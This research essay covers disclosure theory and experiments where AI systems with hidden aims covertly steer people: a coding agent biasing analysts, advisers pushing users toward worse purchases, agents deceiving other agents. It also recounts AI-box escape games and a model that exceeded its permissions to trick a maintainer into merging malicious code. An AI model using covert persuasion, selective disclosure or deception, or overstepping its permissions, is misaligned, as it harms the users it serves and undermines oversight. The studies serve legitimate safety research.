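A sceptical listener can sometimes make selection pointless. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may be vague but may not lie. If he says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a higher price. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. Vagueness earns him only the lowest price consistent with his words, so he may as well tell her the number.

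Economists call this result unravelling. If it held generally, a law against lying would make disclosure laws unnecessary, and a chatbot that could say only true things could not mislead a sufficiently sceptical user. Milgrom reached the same conclusion but stated explicitly that it depends on the buyer being able to detect when the seller is withholding something.

Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, explain how this argument fails when listeners don't know what information could be disclosed. Suppose health inspectors grade restaurants from A to F. A restaurant with an A will post its grade, so customers assume that one without a posted grade has a B at best. Restaurants with a B then post theirs to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on down to F. But a customer who has never heard of the grades can infer nothing from an empty window. Posting a grade can also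 backfire if such customers mistake the grades for a pass-fail system, so an owner who expects this may hide a B even though it is better than average.

People are often too trusting even when they know exactly what the other side could have told them. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 422 people play a simple disclosure game for 45 rounds. One player, the sender, saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate, while senders earned more when the guesses were high. The guessers knew all this and still guessed too high when the sender stayed silent. Many of them were shrewd about withholding numbers when they were the sender.

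When guessers learned the true number after every round, play slowly converged on full unravelling. Play did not converge when they learned the number only if the sender revealed it, or when they got general statistics about how often senders disclosed each number. Even players with full feedback still described senders too trustingly. They seem to have lowered their guesses because they had been fooled, without revising their beliefs about what senders do. Jin and colleagues infer that voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work for rare purchases such as houses and cars. In their experiment, the failure was mainly due to guessers' mistakes. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, note that other researchers have pointed to senders who do not think enough steps ahead, so it is unsettled which side's mistakes matter more.

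### Listeners who do not know what they are missing

Economists distinguish between being uncertain whether a car has been in an accident and being unaware that it could have been. A buyer who has never thought of accidents cannot be sceptical when the seller doesn't mention them.

Li and Schipper (2025) built an experiment around this difference in *Disclosure under Unawareness*. A seller offers up to four units of a good at $4 each. The good has a quality of 2 or 3 and a feature, which is either *a* or *b*. An unaware buyer knows about quality but not that the feature exists, and he calculates his payoffs as if it were *b*. In the following case, the quality is 2 and the feature is *a*.

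| Units bought | Payoff he expects | Payoff he gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |

He buys two units and gets 8. If he had known about the feature, he would have bought one and got 14. The seller takes $8 instead of $4 by not mentioning the feature, even if she is completely open about the quality. When the quality is 3 and the feature is *a*, she has a reason to mention the feature, because an informed buyer then takes four units instead of three. Her silence is therefore bad news, but only a buyer who knows the feature might exist can infer this. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, had already proved that unravelling can fail in this way even when both sides reason carefully about each other.

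In the experiment, unravelling was significantly less common when buyers were unaware of the feature, as Li and Schipper had predicted, but for a different reason than the one in their theory. Some sellers mentioned the feature when it was against their interest, and the buyers became confused. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about outcomes better than the idea that sellers strategically keep quiet.

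Experience does not reliably show people what they have failed to consider. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) describes a game in which each of two players has an option the other has not thought of. One player's best move, given what he knows, never leads him to discover what he is missing, and the other player has no reason to tell him. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) describes a similar case in which a person designs contracts without having thought of everything that affects a contractor's costs. The contractor can earn more by accepting her terms than by telling her what she has missed.

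A firm can inform some people while withholding information from others. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a firm with aware and unaware customers. The more unaware customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, since it does not want to alert them. Better targeting leads to more disclosure because the firm can inform the aware customers without alerting the rest. Someone who measured only the amount of information released would see this as an improvement.

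### Persuasion by interpretation

A listener who has all the facts may still need help interpreting them, which gives the speaker another way to steer her. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study persuaders who add no data and only propose an interpretation of data the listener already has. In their model, she finds an interpretation more convincing the better it explains those data.

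Suppose the retired client thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain fund manager is skilled. She knows that he had two bad years followed by three good ones. These results were mostly luck, and the sequence had a 10% chance of occurring whether or not he is skilled, so it should not change her estimate. But her adviser tells her that skilled managers take two years to start performing well, which would give the sequence a 90% chance of occurring if the manager is skilled and 10% if he is not. Under the adviser's explanation, the overall chance of the sequence is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. She accepts it because the honest explanation gives the sequence only a 10% chance, and her belief that the manager is skilled rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or 79%.

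The better the adviser's account fits the record, the less it can raise the listener's belief. By Bayes's rule, her final belief cannot exceed her prior divided by the overall probability that his account assigns to the record. If the true explanation already made the record 90% likely, any account that fit at least as well could raise her belief from 30% to at most 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. People are therefore easiest to mislead about events that were unlikely under the true explanation, such as runs of luck.

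A second adviser would not necessarily correct the first. Rival persuaders compete to explain the data better, and the explanation that fits best is that the data were bound to turn out as they did. Anyone who believes that learns nothing from the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition tends to stop listeners from learning from the data, which may undo the first adviser's influence but does not lead the listener to the truth. They also find that a persuader with several listeners does better with private, tailored messages, because an explanation that fits one person's prior beliefs may not fit another's.

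A persuader who waits for the facts before choosing a story can escape the averaging rule. After the stock market falls, an adviser can tell his client that shares are dangerous and she needs an annuity. After a rise, he can recommend the same annuity because the gains cannot last. Either story may be plausible by itself, but she should not accept an interpretation of the news in which every outcome favours the annuity. Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, considers a listener who partly protects herself by accepting an interpretation only if it agrees with how often each kind of news occurs. To do this, she must know those frequencies, which is hard for a decision she makes only once. Ispano also finds that incoherent stories of this kind can benefit both sides, so their use does not prove that the listener loses.

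A speaker can combine interpretation with selected evidence. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds framing to the Kamenica and Gentzkow model. Framing is language that may shift the listener's belief in ways that Bayes's rule does not justify. In the courtroom example, suppose a well-chosen description of the defendants makes the judge think 40% are guilty when only 30% are. The prosecutor can now use a test that is positive for two thirds of the innocent. The judge will then convict 77% of defendants and be right 53% of the time, which is worse than if she had heard nothing.

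### How a capability gap removes the protections

Language models already have some skill at choosing what to reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models try to shift other language models' opinions on claims taken from human debates. More capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, produced substantially larger shifts, and reinforcement learning brought a small model to a level comparable with much larger ones. Revealing part of the information often worked better than revealing all or none of it. The study's 45 human participants only judged whether the listeners' reactions were reasonable, so the results are better evidence of models' skill at selecting information than of their influence on people.

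Exact ceilings like the judge's 60% are also hard to calculate outside textbook examples. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who applied the theory to persuasive AI in the forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, expects that in most real cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world. The protections are easier to apply to real decisions, and each part of the capability gap between adviser and listener weakens one of them.

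The client can discount his selection if she knows roughly what he selected from, but his greater information makes that difficult. If she thinks he chose from a few articles when he searched thousands, she will discount too little. A speaker with 100 facts of the earlier kind, instead of 20, could almost always find ten favourable ones to show, even when B is true, and so raise a naive listener's confidence to 98%. This is one reason to care how many facts an AI system can fit into a conversation.

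She could assume the worst about anything he leaves out, as Grossman's buyers do, but only if she knows what a complete answer would contain. He limited the comparison to four products, and if she has never heard of a fifth, she will not notice that it is missing. She could also prefer her own reading of the facts to his, but he has known her for fifteen years and can predict which explanation she will find convincing. He also offers it in private, where nobody with a better explanation will hear it. She will not get the 45 rounds of prompt feedback that led some of Jin and colleagues' players to lower their guesses, because she is buying one annuity and may not learn for decades whether it was a good choice.

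The adviser still has to find a message that works. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues that the computation this requires is an important part of what makes persuasion hard. There are 15,504 ways to choose five facts from 20, and more than eight trillion ways to choose five from 1,000. If the facts all counted equally and separately, any five favourable ones would work. But when their effect depends on how they combine, an adviser who can test more combinations has an advantage that the listener cannot detect from the five facts she receives.

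## Experiments in which AI systems steered people covertly

In theory, a listener has few defences against a well-informed adviser whose aim she does not know, but theory cannot predict how far real people will follow one. Four recent experiments tested this by giving an AI system a hidden aim and letting people talk to it. In two of them, people's choices shifted by tens of percentage points, while in another, eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed almost no one's mind.

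### Honest advice with an assigned lean

In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, where coin flips set an AI coding agent's preferences, the 50 analysts worked for an imaginary farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate from past data how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or closing it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five judgement calls that the analysts had to make:

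| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels of output, with adjustments | Compare changes in output over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms that had enrolled |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

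KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, explains that the hidden instruction that assigned the agent its options also told it not to alter the data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts followed the agent on 86% of the first four decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence.

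The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the policy the agent leaned toward, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that did not fit their own estimate, but this result is even less certain (p = 0.110). A trial with 50 people can easily miss real effects of this size, so these results do not show that the recommendation was safe from influence.

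The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the way it leaned on the first four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This is likely because the choice of measure, method and farms changes the estimate, and the estimate and threshold largely determine what the analyst recommends. A chairperson can similarly steer a committee by setting the order of votes, without arguing for any outcome.

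The agent argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. It did not need tricks to steer the analysts. They neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of decisions. On 77%, the agent gave its view before the analysts gave theirs, and many of them probably had no view yet. An analyst without a view is like the naive listener who hears five true facts and does not ask about the other fifteen.

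The analysts were aware of the influence but not of its aim, and KIberblick reports that none of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent a position. It is less clear whether they knew that the agent had changed their choices. Only 15% mentioned it when they justified those choices, but people asked to justify a decision normally give their reasons without saying who suggested them. An analyst who knew that the agent had convinced her might still have answered with its arguments. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or merely went along.

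Using the agent also had benefits. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. Eleven is a small group, but such a large difference in flaw rates is unlikely to be chance if the two groups were equally skilled. An analyst who refused the agent's help to keep her independence might well have produced a worse analysis.

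The trial has several limitations. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. They used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. The researchers also instructed the agent to argue for a side. An ordinary agent might push less, but it would not be neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts using the same agent could therefore make the same judgement calls and mistake this for independent agreement.

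### Hidden aims and taught tactics

In the farming trial both options were always defensible, so the agent did not lead anyone to a clearly bad choice. Sabour and colleagues tested whether an AI adviser could lead people to one. Each of their 233 participants dealt with three imaginary situations, which for some were purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and for others were personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend or criticism at work.

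Each situation had one good option and three worse ones. For purchases, the worse options were a nonexistent product, an excessive one and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. For personal problems, they were avoiding the problem, venting without reflection and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked to one of three advisers and rated the options again. The first adviser was neutral and tried to help them. The second had the hidden aim of promoting one of the worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that this adviser's instructions expressed the aim as a score: 100 points if the user ended up with the promoted option, 50 for another worse option and none for the best one. The third adviser had the same aim and a set of influence tactics taken from psychology. The conversations lasted at least ten turns,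 and the advisers had each participant's personality profile.

Sabour and colleagues published these results in a 2025 preprint:

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a worse option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Found the adviser helpful | 98% | 87% | 79% |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| **Personal problems** | | | |
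| Switched to a worse option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Found the adviser helpful | 87% | 86% | 76% |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 3% | 8% | 10% |

The hidden aim therefore raised switches to worse options by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for personal problems. The exact size is uncertain, because the preprint's abstract gives 36% for purchases with the neutral adviser, which would reduce the purchase gap to about 27 points. The journal version, published in *PNAS* in September 2026, reports shifts of up to 38 points for purchases and 20 for personal problems, according to Nonalgorithmic.

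These gaps also don't exactly measure the power to steer, because the experiment had no group that decided without an adviser. The neutral adviser did some good, since 32% of its users switched to the best purchase, compared with about 5% of users whose adviser had a hidden aim. Part of the gap therefore reflects help that the second group did not get.

The adviser with tactics did no better than the adviser with only an aim. With about 39 people for each adviser in each type of situation, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. In the ratings, the tactics seemed to make the hidden option more attractive for purchases but less attractive for personal problems. The adviser without a list of tactics could also come up with its own. The result therefore suggests that a language model doesn't need to be taught how to manipulate people, but not that tactics are useless.

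Teaching the adviser tactics made people more suspicious about purchases. More than a quarter of the people who talked to the adviser with these tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, about twice as many as without them. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about this, so others may have noticed such signs without mentioning them.

This study therefore measured unawareness of the adviser's aim. The helpfulness ratings are a less direct measure of this, because someone can suspect that a shop assistant earns a commission and still find her helpful. They do show that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an adviser is serving them. The choices were hypothetical, so people may have examined the advice less carefully than they would have with their own money at stake.

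Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) separated aims from tactics on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. All nine used Gemini 3 Pro.

In what the researchers call explicit steering, the model had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues. In non-explicit steering, it had a covert goal but no instructions to use such cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A comparison group read information cards instead of talking to the model.

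People rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, had at least five exchanges with the model or turned over the cards, and then gave their final view. The researchers then asked them to act on that view, first with a commitment in principle and then with money. This is a stronger test than a rating because the actions had real consequences.

The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Someone who would change her mind as much after reading the cards as after talking to the model would count as unaffected by the conversation. The comparison therefore probably understates how far the model would move someone who had otherwise read nothing.

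Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between public policy, finance and health, and significantly between countries. A company that tested a model only on British voters therefore could not safely conclude much about its effect on Indian patients.

How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it influenced people. This may be partly because the researchers counted every change of belief or behaviour after the conversation, including changes that came from good arguments, so a model could score well with few manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues also cite earlier large experiments in which AI systems persuaded people mainly through the amount of factual information in their messages. Flattery or false urgency can also put people off, as some tactics in the purchase experiment may have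 done. By counting such cues in a model's output, a developer can therefore measure how often it attempts manipulation but not how often it succeeds.

Participants in these studies knew they were talking to an AI model but did not know its goal. Under explicit steering, they also did not know which methods it was instructed to use.

### Persuasion in passing

The people in these experiments had all come to deal with the subject on which the AI system aimed to steer them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade users.

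The researchers built a chatbot platform with common features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three American states. Participants used it for four weeks, during which their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

For eight weeks, one of three groups used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when discussing jobs or personal finances. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

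| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so 0.034 of one is a tiny change. It is barely distinguishable from zero (one-sided p = 0.025), and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect. The one-point change in support could easily be chance, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The open conversation clearly had an effect, but people answered immediately afterwards, when the arguments were fresh, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

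The hidden chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had picked the subject partly because it relates to so many everyday topics, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to every participant's home screen, which brought the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

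Rarity accounts for only part of the weak result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from these people, the average effect on each of them was about:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues get 0.068 from the unrounded figures, which is twice the overall effect but less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings encountered 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

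The rest of the gap probably comes from how little the chatbot said each time. In a typical conversation it used 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose chatbot had an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the same calculation gives 0.14 standard deviations. But the researchers did not plan this comparison, and people who discussed money that day may differ from the others in other ways.

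A smaller experiment on the same platform supports this explanation. Before the main study, the researchers paid all participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was randomly instructed either to present social media favourably or to weigh its pros and cons. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of hints about basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations. Because people were paid to discuss social media, the chatbot did not have to work its opinion into a conversation about something else.

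Of the four studies, this one comes closest to measuring whether people knew anyone was influencing them. Participants with the hidden chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and felt biased. These are averages, so either a few people noticed clearly or many had a vague impression. All participants knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive information, which is more warning than an ordinary user gets.

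A determined company might achieve more than this chatbot did, because Velez and colleagues gave it deliberately cautious instructions and did not train it to be persuasive. But they also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and they expect even smaller effects in a heated election.

### Why the effects differ

The four studies measure different things, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but the effects were large except for that of the hidden persuasion about basic income. An open conversation moved support for basic income by 21 points, Sabour and colleagues' advisers moved choices by about 30 points, and the coding agent got its way on 86% of decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

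Many of the analysts had no opinion about how to weight farms until the agent offered one, whereas most voters started with a position on basic income, and the chatbot argued against it. The results may differ because political views are more settled than professional judgement calls. But settled views cannot explain the tenfold difference between the hidden chatbot and the open conversation, which did move people in the same study, because random assignment gave both groups much the same mix of views. The hidden chatbot also did no better with people whose initial views were weak.

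Covert influence can also affect firmer opinions. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote essays with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. Biased suggestions shifted their views on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking without their being aware of it. The participants had to write about the subject, so the tool's influence didn't depend on the subject happening to come up.

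The effects therefore depend heavily on whether the target is already dealing with the subject. Reliance on the adviser probably matters too, but the evidence is less direct. An analyst had to make the four decisions to finish the report, and the agent was doing much of the work. A voter who asked the chatbot to plan a trip had no decision to make about basic income and had not asked for advice on it.

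General trust in AI seems to be a poor measure of this kind of reliance. It made no reliable difference among the analysts. The hidden chatbot had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted the platform, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The evidence from the purchase experiment is almost as weak (p = 0.09). Someone may distrust an agent in general and still have no time to check what it recommends.

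Suspecting influence, or being warned of it, did not reliably protect people. In the open conversation about basic income, people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them but changed their minds anyway. The adviser that had been taught tactics made more people suspicious than the one that had not, but it led just as many to a worse option. In the autocomplete experiments, warning people about the bias did not stop their attitudes from shifting.

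Noticing can still matter because it gives people a reason to leave. Participants with the hidden chatbot were a little less willing to keep using the platform or recommend it to a friend, although they did not use it measurably less during the study, when the researchers were paying them to. A company that told its chatbot to raise politics more often, or argue harder, would probably lose more users. The coding agent did not face this trade-off because the analysts expected it to make recommendations. It could argue for its assigned side in every decision without seeming out of place.

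## How the power to steer grows with the capability gap, and what limits it

None of the AI systems in these experiments was vastly more intelligent than the people it steered. Some writers expect that a system with such an advantage could talk almost anyone into almost anything. In terms of steering power, this means that for nearly every person and act, some message would raise the probability of the act to almost 100%, however unlikely it was before. Researchers have not measured any effect close to that large.

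### The strong claim and the AI-box games

A well-known version of the claim appears in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" a superintelligent system might have, alongside others such as hacking and strategic planning. A system with this power could recruit human supporters, talk governments into a course of action, and persuade the people confining it to let it out. The case for expecting this is an extrapolation from human ability. Persuasion is a skill in which people differ greatly, and there is no obvious reason why the best human persuader should be near the upper limit.

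The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to make the point with a role-playing game. Starting in 2002, he played an AI confined to a text terminal, against volunteers who were sure they would never release it. They had to keep talking to him for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. He won the first two games. He later played three more for larger stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. He has kept the conversations secret. Other players have since reported both wins and losses.

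His three wins show that a person using only text can sometimes get people to do what they were certain they would not do. They show little about how often this works, since three wins in five games are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The volunteers also knew that nothing dangerous would happen if they gave in, and without transcripts nobody can tell whether their reasons for giving in would carry over to a real AI system. Because both players were human, the games did not test a large gap in intelligence, so they give no evidence that a superior mind would fail and don't show how much better it would do.

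Linch (2026) makes a more modest claim that is easier to test. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* argues that AI systems could soon be meaningfully better than the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in political conversation or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. This would not require messages that hijack a mind the way a software exploit hijacks a program.

### What makes an AI system more persuasive

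The largest set of experiments on this question tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instructed each model to argue openly for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A typical effect was around 10 points, and several changes to the models made it larger:

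| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (developers' own models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

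The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. At the measured rate, adding 40 points through size alone would take about 25 successive tenfold increases in computing power. The trend is not reliable that far out, but it suggests that building larger models is a slow way to make the strong claim true.

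In ordinary conversation, the steering loop used the reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. The system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small open-source model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, so a steerer doesn't need the largest model.

Information about the individual listener helped surprisingly little. The models received people's initial views and their explanations of them, and in some versions also nine demographic and political details. That is much less than a financial adviser learns about a client in fifteen years. On these issues, supplying many facts also seems to have worked on most people, so knowing about the individual added little.

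Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The benefit of asking for facts may depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four newer models. It made little difference to three and cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from about 17 percentage points to 13. All four still beat a campaign video on immigration, raising support for the policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video, although a conversation also takes longer than a video of a minute or less.

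### AI systems against expert persuaders

Beating an advertisement is weak evidence that an AI is a superior persuader, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against people with proven skill, including debaters and canvassers. Most of these people were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues themselves. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

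| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness could be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the public, tournament and debater groups was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

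The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

Of the four parts of a capability gap, speed and volume of communication therefore explain most of this advantage. The AI may also have known more than the debaters, but it could not use much of that knowledge in 50-word messages. The result is weaker evidence about a future system that models its listener much better, because the experiment did not vary that ability.

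Whether listeners felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. A listener who cannot check 37 claims in 15 minutes is in much the same position as the naive listener who hears five selected facts, except that some of the claims may be false.

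These are effects on opinions, but steering power concerns choices. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of 14,779 adults in which one conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%. That is a steering power of at least 19 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

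Five to ten months later, the researchers contacted people again and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This matters more to a steerer who needs a lasting change of mind than to one who wants a single signature or purchase, like the adviser, whose client has to stay convinced only until she signs.

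### Stronger and weaker AI agents

Researchers can set up larger and more varied capability gaps when the target is also an AI system. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed AI agents to influence other agents by persuasion, deception or threats. All the models they tested could do this to some extent, but no clear ranking of persuaders emerged. A model's success depended heavily on the setting and on which model it faced.

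In one setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The first agent got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs when it was not instructed to use undue influence, and in 36.3% when it was instructed to persuade. Another 34.9% of the persuasion runs ended with no meeting, most often when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the persuader turned down. With deception, the first agent got its preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and fewer runs ended without a meeting. The targets resisted open pressure better than false information, which they often had no means of checking.

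In another setting, two agents did research together, and one had a hidden aim of diverting the other to an unproductive direction. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini had little success. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was paired with another copy of itself, it raised the likelihood that the other copy would change direction by more than 62 percentage points. The two copies were equally intelligent, so the first one's only advantage was knowing about the hidden aim. Some of the differences between models may reflect willingness rather than ability, because certain models often refused to use their assigned tactics.

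### Why so little shows up outside experiments

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds almost no effect of AI persuasion on politics, though we would expect some by now if AI systems are this persuasive. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and then did worse than the polls had predicted. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations drew significant engagement from a real audience.

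One campaign used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If these long conversations moved votes by 19 points, as much as the ten-minute chats moved petition signatures, the campaign would gain between three and seven votes for every 10,000 people it contacted.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments remove the hardest part of persuasion, which is getting people's attention. Participants volunteer their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise calls persuasiveness the easy part and attention the hard part. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100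 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but would not transform an election. The AI-box games also guaranteed attention, because their rules did not let the gatekeeper walk away.

One reply is that most of the election spending went on advertisements, whose effect is hard to infer from tests of conversation, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Another is that the influence operations OpenAI catches may be clumsier than the ones it misses. Organisations may also be slow to adopt the technology. Linch observes that people in persuasion-heavy industries use language models no more than other office workers, and judges that current systems fall somewhere between an average person and a professional at persuasion in the real world. Linch's earlier article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), also argues that researchers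 understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

A stronger reply is that some steerers already have the target's attention. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with chatbots every week. The subject still has to come up, and it rarely did in the eight-week experiment with hidden political persuasion. But when a client asks an adviser what to do with her savings, the adviser already has her attention and she has raised the subject herself. The election evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that AI systems can currently win over a reluctant public, but hardly at all against the idea that they can steer people who come to them for advice.

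Attempts also occur outside experiments. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge exceeded its permissions and tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

### Limits on predicting a person

A steerer with the target's full attention still has to predict what each message will do, and some of what people do looks random, at least to anyone without far better data. In the example with two framings, even a steerer who knew everyone's type for certain failed with a quarter of them.

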